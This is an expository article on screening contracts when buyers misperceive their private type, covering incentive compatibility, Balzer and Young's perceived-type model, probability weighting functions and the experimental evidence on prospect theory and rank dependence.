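# Probability Weighting, Conservatism Bias and Contracts for People Who Misperceive Their Private Information

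## Private information, contracts and the type a person thinks they have

Contract theory studies agreements in which one party sets the terms and another accepts them, refuses them or picks among them. The party who sets the terms often lacks a fact that the other one has. A car dealer does not know how much a customer wants the car, and an employer does not know how likely a worker is to succeed at a project. One solution is to offer terms that lead people to sort themselves by that fact, which economists call screening. The standard theory assumes that people know their own private fact exactly. More recent work derives how the contract changes when they get it wrong.

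*Mechanism Design with Endogenous Perception* (Balzer and Young, 2025) uses the example of a buyer who inspects a car, estimates what it is worth to her, and then chooses from the dealer's offers. A buyer who prepares works out which features matter for her needs, so she checks the mileage and the engine. A buyer who does not prepare notices the car's size and look but doesn't think to check anything else. Both may then choose sensibly from the offers, differing only in what they think the car is worth to them.

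### Menus and truthful choice

A person's true type, θ, is the private fact that matters for the contract. Here it is what the car is really worth to the buyer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dealer does not see θ, but he knows how common each value is among his customers. He posts a menu of options, each pairing an amount or quality q with a payment t. (For a single indivisible good, q can be the probability of getting it.) A buyer of type θ who takes the option (q, t) gets a payoff of qθ − t. She is indifferent to risk, and each extra unit of q is worth more to her the higher her type.

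A menu is incentive compatible if each person believes that the option meant for them is their best choice. Many reasonable-looking arrangements fail this test. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), gives the example of a sale in which the object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. A seller with value $0 who reports it truthfully earns $10 from a $20 buyer and $50 from a $100 buyer, or $30 on average. If he claims $80 instead, he loses the sale to the $20 buyer but earns $90 from the $100 buyer, or $45 on average. So he lies, and the plan no longer does what the mediator intended.

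For a menu, ruling out such lies comes down to comparing pairs of buyers. Suppose the lower of two types is offered more quality than the higher. If the higher type finds the extra quality not worth its extra price, the lower type, who values quality less, must find the same. She would then switch to the other option. Quality therefore has to rise with the type, or at least never fall. In symbols, let θ be the higher type and θ′ the lower. Neither wants the other's option:

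θq(θ) − t(θ) ≥ θq(θ′) − t(θ′)

θ′q(θ′) − t(θ′) ≥ θ′q(θ) − t(θ)

Adding the two lines cancels the payments and leaves (θ − θ′)(q(θ) − q(θ′)) ≥ 0. Since θ is larger than θ′, q(θ) cannot be smaller than q(θ′).

The same two lines pin down the payments. Let U(θ) = θq(θ) − t(θ) be the surplus that type θ keeps. Rearranging gives

(θ − θ′)q(θ′) ≤ U(θ) − U(θ′) ≤ (θ − θ′)q(θ).

Now bring the two types close together. Both bounds close in on the same rate, so surplus must grow with the type at exactly the rate q. Summing that growth from type 0 upwards and solving for the payment gives

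t(θ) = θq(θ) − ∫q(x)dx − U(0),

where the integral runs from 0 to θ. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved that the converse holds too: any non-decreasing q, with payments built this way, is incentive compatible. The designer's real choice is therefore q. Once he has settled who gets what quality, the only freedom left in the prices is the constant U(0), the surplus of the lowest type. If people can walk away, U(0) cannot be negative, and a seller who wants profit sets it to zero.

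The integral in the formula is the information rent, the surplus a designer must leave to a person so that they do not pose as another type. Screening slides from Aalto University give a simple example. Some buyers value a unit of quality at 1 and others at 2, and quality q costs the seller q² to provide. Suppose a quarter of the buyers are the high type. A seller who could see types would sell quality 1/2 to low types for 1/2 and quality 1 to high types for 2, and he would keep all the surplus. If he cannot see types, a high type can gain 1/2 by taking the low option, so he must cut the price of the high option from 2 to 3/2 to keep her from switching. He earns more if he also reduces the low option to quality 1/3 at price 1/3, solely to make it less attractive to high types. A high type would then gain only 1/3 by taking it, so he can charge her 5/3, and his profit per buyer rises from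 5/16 to 1/3. Once high types make up half of the buyers, the seller drops the low option.

By the revelation principle, a truthful menu can reproduce whatever a dealer could achieve by haggling, running a questionnaire or making offers in several rounds, so considering only menus loses no generality. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and gives a short proof. Suppose that in some scheme a person of type θ does best by sending the message m(θ). A new scheme could instead ask for the person's type and deliver the outcome that m would have produced for the reported type. Reporting a false type θ′ would then have the same result as sending m(θ′) did before, so it could not leave the person better off than telling the truth. As Myerson puts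 it, a bidder who could gain from a lie in the new scheme could have gained in the old one by "lying to himself".

### The accurate buyer as a benchmark

Suppose true types θ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs the seller nothing. At a single price p, a share 1 − p of potential buyers have θ above p and buy, so revenue per potential buyer is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. At that price, those who buy each gain a surplus of θ − 1/2, which averages 1/4 among them and 1/8 across all potential buyers.

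A richer menu cannot earn more than a single price of 1/2. Substituting the payment formula into expected revenue, with U(0) = 0, and changing the order of integration gives revenue as the integral of q(θ)(2θ − 1) over all types. In the factor 2θ − 1, θ is what the buyer would pay for a unit of quality. The remaining θ − 1 comes from the rent that the seller must leave to every higher type when type θ receives quality. The factor is negative below 1/2 and positive above, so the seller should give nothing to the lower half of types and everything to the upper half, which a price of 1/2 achieves. Myerson has the same example on a scale of 0 to 100, with a price of 50 and revenue of 25.

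If everyone got the good, the total surplus would be 1/2, the average type. The seller gets 1/4 and the buyers get 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is lost because people who value the good at less than its price don't buy it, even though it costs nothing to produce. This loss occurs without anyone making a mistake. When buyers do misjudge, these figures are the benchmark, and misjudgement doesn't account for the whole shortfall from 1/2.

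### Perceived types

Now suppose the buyer misreads θ. Her perceived type, π, is the type she thinks she has and acts on. The perception rule, which Balzer and Young call a "perception-generating process", turns a true type into a perceived type. A deterministic rule assigns a single π to each θ. With a random rule, two buyers for whom the car has the same real worth may judge its worth differently, perhaps because one was tired.

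The buyer picks the option for type π, thinking it gives her πq(π) − t(π), but it really gives her θq(π) − t(π). Her actual payoff minus the one she expects is (θ − π)q(π), so a given overestimate hurts her more when she buys more. The dealer can sort customers only by the type they think they have, so the incentive constraints apply to π rather than θ, which affects the menus he will want to post.

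The revelation principle still holds when people misperceive their types. Balzer and Young point out that a person who believes her type is π behaves in any scheme just as someone whose type really was π would, so the proof works with π in place of θ. A "truthful" report is then a sincere one, which may still be incorrect.

Judging how well people choose also requires the content of a perception, e(π), which is the average true type among people who hold the perceived type π. The average is enough because the payoff is linear in θ. People who share the perception π and take the option (q, t) get e(π)q − t on average, however their true types are spread around e(π). A perception rule is unbiased if e(π) equals π for every perception that occurs, and biased otherwise.

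For an unbiased case, suppose again that types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but that a buyer can tell only which half she is in. She perceives her type as 1/4 in the lower half and 3/4 in the upper half. Almost every buyer is wrong about her own type, but these are the average types in each half, so e(π) = π. At a price of 0.6, the whole upper half buys. Buyers with types between 0.5 and 0.6 lose, but the group gains 0.15 per head, and no one in it could have chosen better given what she knew. Across all buyers, the surplus is 0.075, which is 0.005 less than accurate buyers would get at that price.

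In a biased case that Balzer and Young also use, every buyer perceives her type as the square root of its true value. A buyer whose true type is 1/4 believes it is 1/2, and because no other true type produces that perception, e(1/2) = 1/4. In general, e(π) = π². If the price stays at the benchmark of 1/2, everyone with a true type of at least 1/4 now buys, and those between 1/4 and 1/2 pay more than the good is worth to them. Buyer surplus falls from 1/8 to 3/32, while the seller's revenue rises from 1/4 to 3/8. The seller gains more than buyers lose because the good costs nothing and more people now have it, so total surplus rises from 3/8 to 15/32.

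The square-root rule loses no information, because a buyer who knew the rule could square her perception and recover θ exactly. Buyers who see only their half cannot recover θ, but they make the best use of the information they have. Noise and bias can also occur together.

A rule can be biased even if perceptions are right on average. In Balzer and Young's example of "fictitious information", every buyer's true type is 1/2, but each buyer's perception is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the product. Perceptions average 1/2, as the true types do. But e(π) is 1/2 for every π, so a buyer who perceives 0.9 predictably overestimates their type. At a price of 0.6, four in ten buyers purchase, and each loses 0.1. An advertisement with no content could plausibly have this effect.

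### What the person is assumed to understand

Balzer and Young assume that the buyer understands the contract, including what each option contains and costs. She misreads only her own type and never doubts that reading. Models of a fixed misperception need all of these assumptions, which hold until a model lets people choose whether to be attentive.

The results depend mostly on the assumption that people don't doubt their perception. A buyer who suspected her own perception, and knew the rule behind it, would act on e(π) instead of π, and bias would disappear from her choices. Balzer and Young defend the assumption by citing experiments by Benjamin Enke (2020), in which people treat what they have seen as all there is. The assumption fits the careless car buyer well, since she can hardly correct for an engine she never thought about, but it fits less well where people buy the same thing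 often and learn from regret.

The assumption that people understand the contract perfectly is another simplification. Some researchers have built separate models of people who are confused by complicated rules, and others test people's understanding directly. The blog post *Behavioral market design (in the JEP)* (2024) lists a journal symposium on "behavioral incentive compatibility", in which David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson discuss how to test whether a mechanism that is incentive compatible in theory is also incentive compatible in practice. The assumption seems mild for a posted price but is much stronger for a long menu of insurance plans, where a bad choice could come from misunderstanding the contracts or from misperceiving one's own type.

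Calling θ the true type also needs a justification. If the buyer simply enjoys a handsome car, her high valuation is a taste and there is nothing to correct. Balzer and Young allow for an interpretation in which the buyer's careful and careless selves want different things, and they measure bias against what the careful self wants. The predictions about who buys do not depend on this choice of benchmark, but every statement about how much a misperception harms the buyer does.

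### Where the approach comes from

Economists came late to contracts for people who make mistakes. Kőszegi (2014), in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, quotes a leading 2005 textbook as saying that relatively few studies had examined what alternative models of choice imply for optimal contracts. Within a decade there were enough studies to fill a long survey. The most common assumptions in them were loss aversion (losses weigh more than equal gains), present bias (immediate rewards get extra weight), dislike of inequality, and overconfidence. Nearly all of the models paired one such agent with a fully rational principal, usually a profit-seeking firm. Kőszegi also describes a new topic called exploitative contracting, which studies terms whose main purpose is to profit from a customer's error. The case of a dealer who knows that his customers overrate the car belongs to this topic.

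Kőszegi left out models in which people optimise subject to costs of thinking or of acquiring information, arguing that psychological evidence did not yet firmly support them. Balzer and Young combine such costs with the systematic error studied in behavioural work. A model of information costs alone cannot produce systematic error, because its beliefs must be right on average at every perception. In Balzer and Young's model, people weigh the cost of accuracy against what is at stake. They note that earlier behavioural researchers took the bias as given and asked how to design institutions around it, whereas in their model the terms of the contract can also change whether the bias appears. To get this result, they restrict the model to one person, a payoff linear in the type, and only two states of mind, attentive or not.

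The perception rule is left unspecified so that it can represent different findings from psychology. Probability weighting and conservatism bias are both modeled as deterministic rules. Probability weighting distorts a probability as the person uses it, and conservatism bias keeps the person's estimate too close to the average type.

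## Probability weighting and how it distorts a private probability

A probability weighting function, written w(p), replaces a known probability p with the weight that p carries in a person's choice. It rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, so any distortion affects only events that are neither impossible nor certain. Researchers most often report an inverse-S shape, with w(p) above p for small probabilities and below p for larger ones. Someone with such a curve might pay $18 for a one-in-ten chance of $100, but only $79 for a nine-in-ten chance.

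Probability weighting adapts an older idea, that of transforming the prizes. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli used it to explain why people pay little for a gamble with a huge average prize: each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, remarks that most people feel "a moment's disappointment" when they first hear caution explained this way, because a utility curve seems to describe how someone feels about money, while caution is about risk. Transforming the probabilities instead is a natural alternative, but the first attempts went wrong because they transformed the wrong probabilities.

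### Weighting the chance of doing at least so well

The obvious rule is to multiply each prize by the weight of its own probability and add up the results. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this rule a central place in their prospect theory of 1979. It works for a single prize but not for several. Take a curve with w(0.1) = 0.179 and w(0.2) = 0.256, count money at face value, and compare two lotteries:

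- A gives a 20% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing.
- B gives a 10% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $99, and otherwise nothing.

B is A with a dollar taken off half of the winning tickets, so nobody should prefer it. But the rule values A at 0.256 × 100 = $25.60 and B at 0.179 × 100 + 0.179 × 99 = $35.62. Raising the $99 prize towards $100 increases the value of B until the two prizes are equal. Then two 10% chances become one 20% chance, and the value drops by about $10. Wakker shows that any increasing curve other than the straight line w(p) = p has this problem somewhere, because there are always two probabilities whose weights do not add up to the weight of their sum.

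The error can be enormous. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, construct a lottery with a 1% chance of nothing and 99 other prizes, each with a 1% chance and each within a tenth of a cent of $1. With Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates of the curve, the rule values this lottery at $6.90, more than six times its best prize. Strictly, the 1979 formula leaves the lowest prize unweighted, but Abdellaoui and colleagues get the same absurd value either way. (In the comparison of A and B the lowest prize is zero, so the difference has no effect.)

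Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, found the repair, which economists now call rank dependence. The person orders the prizes from best to worst and applies w to the chance of getting at least a given prize. In lottery B the chance of at least $99 is 20%, and the chance of the extra dollar on top is 10%. B is therefore worth 0.256 × 99 + 0.179 × 1 = $25.52, slightly less than A, as it should be. For prizes x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the value is

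w(p₁)x₁ + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)]x₂ + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)]xₙ.

The weights in this sum always add up to 1. The method preserves dominance because making a prize worse never raises the probability of winning at least a given amount, and w never rises when a probability falls. Abdellaoui and colleagues credit Quiggin with showing that, under mild assumptions, no other way of weighting probabilities preserves dominance. Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank dependence in their 1992 revision of prospect theory.

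Under this rule, the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. On the curve above, a 10% chance of the best outcome has a weight of 0.18, and a 10% chance of the worst has a weight of 1 − w(0.9), or about 0.21. A 10% chance of an outcome in between, with a 50% chance of something better and a 40% chance of something worse, has a weight of only 0.07.

### Three curves and their parameters

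The numbers so far come from a formula derived by Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

Prelec started from the common-ratio effect, a pattern in how people choose between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000. If the chance of the $10,000 falls to 1/2, expected utility theory requires a 1/4 chance of the $30,000 to match it, but this person is indifferent at 1/6. Prelec's main axiom is that such patterns persist when winning takes several independent successes in a row. With two successes, for example, if some other sum for sure matches a 1/4 chance of $30,000, then a 1/4 chance of that sum must match a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Given a few background conditions, this axiom implies that the weights follow the formula above. The indifferences in the example correspond to an α of about 0.73.

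The parameter α controls how curved the function is. If β = 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at p = 1/e, about 0.37, for any α, and its slope there equals α. When α is also 1, there is no distortion. As α falls towards 0, the curve flattens into a step, and the person treats nearly every uncertain prospect alike. Raising β lowers the curve. With α = 0.65, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowers w(0.5) from 0.45 to 0.39 and moves the crossing point from 0.37 to about 0.19.

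With α = 0.65 and β = 1, the values that Prelec plots against other researchers' estimates, the formula gives these weights and slopes:

| p | w(p) | slope of w at p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.067 | 2.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 3.12 |

A second form is linear in log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and this form makes the logarithm of the weighted odds a straight-line function of the logarithm of the true odds:

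ln[w/(1 − w)] = γ ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln δ.

The slope γ works similarly to α, since a value below 1 pulls all odds towards a common point. The parameter δ raises or lowers the curve. A probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5 if δ = 1, and 0.44 if δ = 0.8. The two forms can usually produce similar curves in the middle of the range, but the log-odds form separates the curve's slope from its height more cleanly, because the weights of p and 1 − p always add up to 1 when δ = 1.

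The power form, w(p) = p^c, has a single parameter. An exponent below 1 puts the whole curve above the diagonal, and an exponent above 1 puts it below. The square-root rule in the earlier example of a biased buyer is the power form with c = 1/2. The power form is Prelec's formula with α = 1 and β = c, so it has no inverse-S shape. It can represent a person who overrates all chances, but not one who buys both a lottery ticket and insurance because they overweight small chances of both gains and losses.

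### Optimism, pessimism and insensitivity

A weighting curve can depart from the diagonal in two ways, which have different consequences for a contract. *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2024), following earlier work by Wakker, separates motivational departures from cognitive ones. The motivational departures are optimism and pessimism. Optimism gives good outcomes too much weight and corresponds to a concave curve, such as √p. Pessimism gives bad outcomes too much weight and corresponds to a convex curve, such as p². The cognitive departure is likelihood insensitivity, a limit that makes a person react too little to differences between middling probabilities and too much to differences near 0 and 1.

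Prelec's curve with β = 1 mainly makes a person less sensitive to changes in probability. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the weight rises by 0.61 instead of 0.8, or about three quarters of the actual change. The curve is also a little pessimistic, giving p = 0.5 a weight of 0.45.

An optimist and an insensitive person may both give a 10% chance a weight of 0.18. But the optimist gives a 90% chance a weight above 0.9, while the insensitive person gives it a weight below 0.9. A seller who has only seen customers overpay for long shots therefore can't conclude that they will overpay for near-certainties.

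The slope of w determines how strongly someone reacts to a difference between two probabilities. A small difference in p produces a larger difference in weight where the slope is above 1, and a smaller one where it is below 1. On the curve in the table, the slope exceeds 1 for probabilities below about 0.07 and above about 0.83. Raising a chance from 50% to 60% adds only 7 points of weight, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 21.

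The slope of the weighting function is easy to confuse with its height, which is the weight itself. At p = 0.1, the weight is 0.18, so the person overweights the probability, but the slope is 0.87, so they under-react to small changes in it. At p = 0.9, they underweight the probability and over-react to changes in it. Height affects whether someone accepts a given offer, while slope affects whether people with different chances choose differently.

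Near zero, the over-reaction is to differences in probability, not to ratios. On the same curve, a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of about 0.004, which is four thousand times its true probability. A second chance in a million adds 0.0008, some 800 times the true increase, but this raises the total weight by only a fifth even though the probability has doubled. Prelec regards this small proportional increase as a virtue of the formula, since two chances in a million feel much like one.

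### From weights to a perceived type

Probability weighting can be used in a contract only if the private fact is a probability. Balzer and Young let the true type θ be the chance that the buyer will value the good at all. Suppose the car dealer also sells tow bars. A tow bar is worth 1 to a customer who later buys a caravan and nothing to one who doesn't, and only the customer knows how likely she is to buy one. If she weights that chance, her perceived type is π = w(θ), and she values an option (q, t) at w(θ)q − t.

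At a price of 0.15, a customer with a 10% chance of needing the tow bar buys it because she weights that chance as 0.18, and she loses 0.05 on average. At a price of 0.80, a customer with an 85% chance refuses because her weight is only 0.74, and she forgoes an average gain of 0.05. The same weighting curve makes some customers too willing to buy and others too reluctant. As with the square-root rule, each perception comes from only one true type, so e(0.18) is 0.1. Weighting is therefore biased everywhere except where the curve meets the diagonal.

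This translation relies on rank dependence. After paying t, the customer has q − t with probability θ and −t otherwise. She is therefore sure of at least −t and has a chance θ of gaining q on top, so she values the prospect at w(θ)q − t. If she weighted each outcome separately, the two weights would not add up to 1, and the weighting would distort the price too. At θ = 0.5 she would count a payment of 1 as only 0.91. The 1992 version of prospect theory uses separate curves, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses. It yields Balzer and Young's expression only if w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p) and losses weigh no more than equal gains.

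Balzer and Young's buyer distorts θ but does not distort q, which is a further restriction when q is the probability of getting the good rather than an amount of it. With θ = 0.5 and q = 0.2, she gives the option a weight of 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. If she instead combined the two probabilities first and then distorted the resulting 10% chance of both getting the good and wanting it, the weight would be 0.18, twice as much. González-Jiménez makes this second assumption about the workers in his model. Balzer and Young's version suits quantities and qualities better than lotteries, where a buyer could well distort both probabilities.

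### False beliefs and curved utility

A customer who gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.18 chooses the same tow bar at the same price as one who wrongly believes that her chance is 18%, so the two are interchangeable in Balzer and Young's model. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask each her chance of buying a caravan, since the first will say 10% and the second 18%. Evidence about how often people like her buy caravans would correct the second customer's belief, but the first already knows her chance.

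Bets on opposite outcomes also distinguish probability weighting from a false belief. Someone with a false belief about a coin may think heads has a 45% chance, but must then give tails 55%. A person with the weighting curve above values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 45 cents and a bet that pays $1 on tails at 45 cents, although the two bets together pay $1 for certain. If money counts at face value, no probabilities that add up to 1 could produce both values.

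Curved utility, the other rival explanation, can also lead a person to turn down some fair gambles, because extra money matters less and less to them. But under expected utility, each additional percentage point of probability is worth the same, whether the chance rises from 0 to 1% or from 50% to 51%. Prelec gives a pair of choices that no utility curve can explain. A person prefers $100,000 for sure to a coin toss for $300,000, but also prefers one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. The first choice implies that $100,000 has more than half the utility of $300,000, and the second implies that it has less than half.

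In practice, probability weighting and utility are harder to separate than this suggests. If every gamble on offer has a single prize, choices depend only on the product w(p)u(x), where u(x) is the utility of the prize. Raising both factors to the same positive power leaves every choice unchanged. Abdellaoui and colleagues make this objection to an experiment by Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger. A slightly curved utility function and a straight one fit its results equally well once the weights are adjusted to match. In Prelec's formula, the adjustment multiplies β and leaves α unchanged. Single-prize gambles can therefore identify the curvature of the weighting function, but they can't distinguish a pessimist from someone who values each extra dollar less than the last.

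### Error or preference

The word "misperception" fits a false belief better than probability weighting. A customer who sincerely says that her chance is 10% has perceived her type correctly. Her perceived type π = 0.18 then describes how she chooses, not necessarily what she believes. Whether she has made a mistake depends on why she weights a 10% chance as 0.18.

Much of the literature on contracts treats probability weighting as a mistake. Balzer and Young list it among processing errors, and González-Jiménez writes of a principal who can exploit an agent's "probabilistic mistakes". The best support for this reading would be evidence that people show the same pattern when there is no risk, because their attitude to risk could not then explain it. Oprea (2024) reports such evidence in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, from sure payments described in the format of a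 lottery. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, Banki and colleagues (2025) attribute this evidence to confused participants, but Oprea disputes their objection.

On the other reading, w represents a preference about risk, just as a utility curve represents a preference about money. Prelec says the common-ratio effect contradicts expected utility "but not common sense", since certainty is very different from a coin toss, while one chance in a million is hardly different from two. Rank dependence strengthens this position. Under the 1979 rule, a person could choose a dominated lottery, a choice almost anyone would regret once they noticed the dominance. Quiggin's rule removes those choices, and someone could fully understand the remaining pattern and still endorse it.

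Probability weighting is harder to defend as a preference when the gamble is repeated. A customer with the curve in the table will pay 0.15 for a 10% chance of 1, because its weight is 0.18. If she is offered a hundred such independent chances one at a time, she will accept each, paying 15 in all. But the total payoff is likely to be close to 10, so if she considers the hundred as a single gamble, she will value it at about 10 under the same curve and rank-dependent rule, and refuse to pay 15. To defend both choices as preferences, she would need a reason to care about each small risk separately when she ends up with only the total. The objection is much weaker for a purchase she makes once in her life.

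The components of weighting may also differ in whether they are errors or tastes. A pessimist who pays for security gets something people often say they want. The benefit of insensitivity, which makes a 50% chance and a 60% chance seem closer than they are, is less clear. González-Jiménez describes insensitivity as a cognitive limit, and on that account it would be an error even if pessimism were a taste.

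Whether weighting is an error or a preference changes what counts as the customer's true type but not what she picks from a given menu, as with the taste for a handsome car. If it is an error, her type is θ, and she overpaid when she gave 0.15 for a 10% chance. If it is a preference, her type in the contract is w(θ), and she got what she wanted for less than it was worth to her. The distinction also affects what closer attention would do. Balzer and Young assume that an attentive buyer values the option at θq − t, so the weighting disappears with enough care. But a customer whose weights are a considered preference would still buy the tow bar after thinking it over.

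## Experimental evidence on probability weighting

Researchers infer weighting curves from choices because they cannot observe them directly. Most ask for certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people find as good as a gamble. If someone values a 10% chance of $25 at $4.50, and the value of money is proportional to the amount, then a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 4.50/25 = 0.18. But if the value of money grows only as its 0.88th power, the same answer implies a weight of 0.22. The accuracy of an estimated weighting curve therefore depends on the accuracy of the utility estimate.

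In 2000 Mohammed Abdellaoui published a two-step method that measures utility first and then the weighting function w, without assuming a formula for either. Suppose one gamble pays $100 if it succeeds and $20 if it fails. A second gamble has the same odds but pays only $10 if it fails, and the researcher raises its prize for success until the person finds the two equally good, say at $130. The researcher then replaces the $100 with $130 and repeats the question, which might give $165. Each increase makes up for the same $10 difference at the same odds, so going from $100 to $130 is worth as much to this person as going from $130 to $165. The second step uses these amounts to measure w. If the person finds $130 for sure as good as a 60% chance of $165 and a 40% chance of $100, then w(0.6) is one half, because the utility of $130 is halfway between the utilities of $100 and $165.

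These gambles have two non-zero prizes, so the method avoids the confounding of pessimism with curved utility that occurs in single-prize gambles. However, a mistake at an early step carries over to all the later ones.

### Estimates from the laboratory

The best-known estimates come from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 article. They had 25 graduate students value two-outcome gambles by accepting or rejecting lists of sure amounts. Compared with the average payoff, the students mostly overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones. With losses they did the reverse, giving up too much to avoid an unlikely loss and gambling to escape a likely one. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve

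w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

in which γ = 1 means no distortion, and got a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Richard Gonzalez and George Wu (1999) had ten people each value 165 gambles, enough to draw a separate curve for each person. The log-odds form fitted the median answers with a slope γ of 0.44 and a height δ of 0.77. The individual curves varied widely in height, so some participants overweighted most probabilities while others underweighted most.

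A more recent estimate comes from Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. They fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to their own participants' answers and got a γ of 0.715. The three sets of estimates imply these weights for gains:

| p | Tversky and Kahneman | Gonzalez and Wu | Bernheim and Sprenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.036 |
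| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

These curves describe a typical participant, and some people don't fit them. Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper (2010) collected certainty equivalents from 448 people in Zurich and Beijing and used a statistical model to sort them into types. About 80% distorted probabilities substantially, while the other 20% came close to valuing each gamble at its average payoff. Olivier L'Haridon and Ferdinand Vieider (2019) extended the measurements to 2,939 students in 30 countries. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite their results as evidence that people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes, though the strength of the distortion differs between countries.

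Estimates such as a weight of 0.79 or 0.71 for a 90% chance also depend partly on how participants are asked. When Oprea had participants state a value instead of choosing from a list of prices, they undervalued likely gains more.

### Insurance deductibles

Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari, Ted O'Donoghue and Joshua Teitelbaum (2013) looked for probability weighting outside the laboratory, in the deductibles that 4,170 households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the policyholder pays, and a lower deductible means a higher premium. Barseghyan and colleagues used claims records to estimate each household's chance of making a claim. The households chose as if a 2% chance had a weight of about 0.08, a 5% chance 0.11 and a 10% chance 0.16.

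These distortions are large. If a household with a 5% chance of a claim lowers its deductible from $500 to $250, it saves $12.50 on average. If it gives that 5% chance a weight of 0.11, it will pay up to $27.50 for the change, even if it is otherwise risk-neutral.

The estimates are close to the Prelec curve from the previous section, which gives weights of 0.09, 0.13 and 0.18 at the same three probabilities. But between 2% and 10%, the households' weights rise by 8 percentage points, exactly as much as the probability does. So although the households overpay for insurance, riskier ones still value it more than safer ones do, and by about the right amount. An insurer could charge them all more, and they would be no harder to separate by risk.

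As with the tow bar, these choices cannot show whether households know the chance and weight it, or are wrong about it. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore use the term "probability distortions", which covers both. Accurate private knowledge is a less likely explanation. Some households surely know they are riskier than their records suggest, but others know they are safer, and the two groups should roughly balance.

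The implications of probability weighting also depend on how households group their risks. Bernheim and Sprenger point out that considering car and home insurance together, rather than separately, changes how the outcomes rank.

### Odds learned from experience

In nearly all the laboratory studies, the researcher tells participants the odds. When people have to learn the odds by sampling, the pattern reverses, and they choose as if they underweighted rare outcomes. In the best-known demonstration, by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004), some students read a description of each gamble, while others pressed buttons to draw from it as often as they liked before choosing. When the choice was between 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of 32 points, 48% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled.

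Much of this reversal may have nothing to do with probability weighting. The students typically made about 15 draws, or about seven from each option. A 10% event fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time, and a student who never saw the 32 points had no reason to take the gamble. Such a student has a false belief about the odds but could still have an ordinary weighting curve.

Practice also weakens probability weighting. Oprea cites experiments by Gijs van de Kuilen and others in which the usual anomalies shrank or disappeared as people gained experience with the choices. *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar effect from a model in which people think about rare outcomes too often but come to understand a risk better over time.

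### The dispute over rank dependence

Most estimates of w come from gambles with only two outcomes, where testing rank dependence requires further assumptions about the shapes of the curves. Bernheim and Sprenger devised a more direct test with three outcomes. In one example, a gamble offers a 40% chance of a prize X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. They raised the $24 by $5 and asked how much they could cut the $18 before the participant preferred the original gamble. The acceptable cut measures the weight of the $24 prize relative to that of the $18 prize.

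The experimenters then varied X. The $24 prize is the middle one when X is $30 and the best when X is $21. On the Prelec curve, its weight should be w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.21 as the middle prize and w(0.3) = 0.32 as the best. The $18 prize is the worst in both cases, so its weight stays at 0.40. The acceptable cut should therefore rise from $2.63 to $4.04. The actual averages were $4.34 and $4.32, respectively.

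Across three sets of probabilities, the change in rank altered the cut by 3% at most, and Bernheim and Sprenger ruled out an effect larger than 7% with 95% confidence. Standard estimates of the curve predict a change of 22% to 46%. The same participants did distort probabilities when the ranks stayed fixed. Their responses imply a curve about 19% flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9.

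Weights that depend on probability but not on rank suggest the 1979 rule, under which splitting a prize into two nearly equal ones makes a gamble more valuable. Bernheim and Sprenger also tested this by replacing a prize with two prizes slightly above and below it, each with half the probability. Participants valued the split gamble less, whereas the 1979 rule predicts a jump in value and rank dependence predicts almost no change. Bernheim and Sprenger tentatively suggest that people dislike gambles with many outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand.

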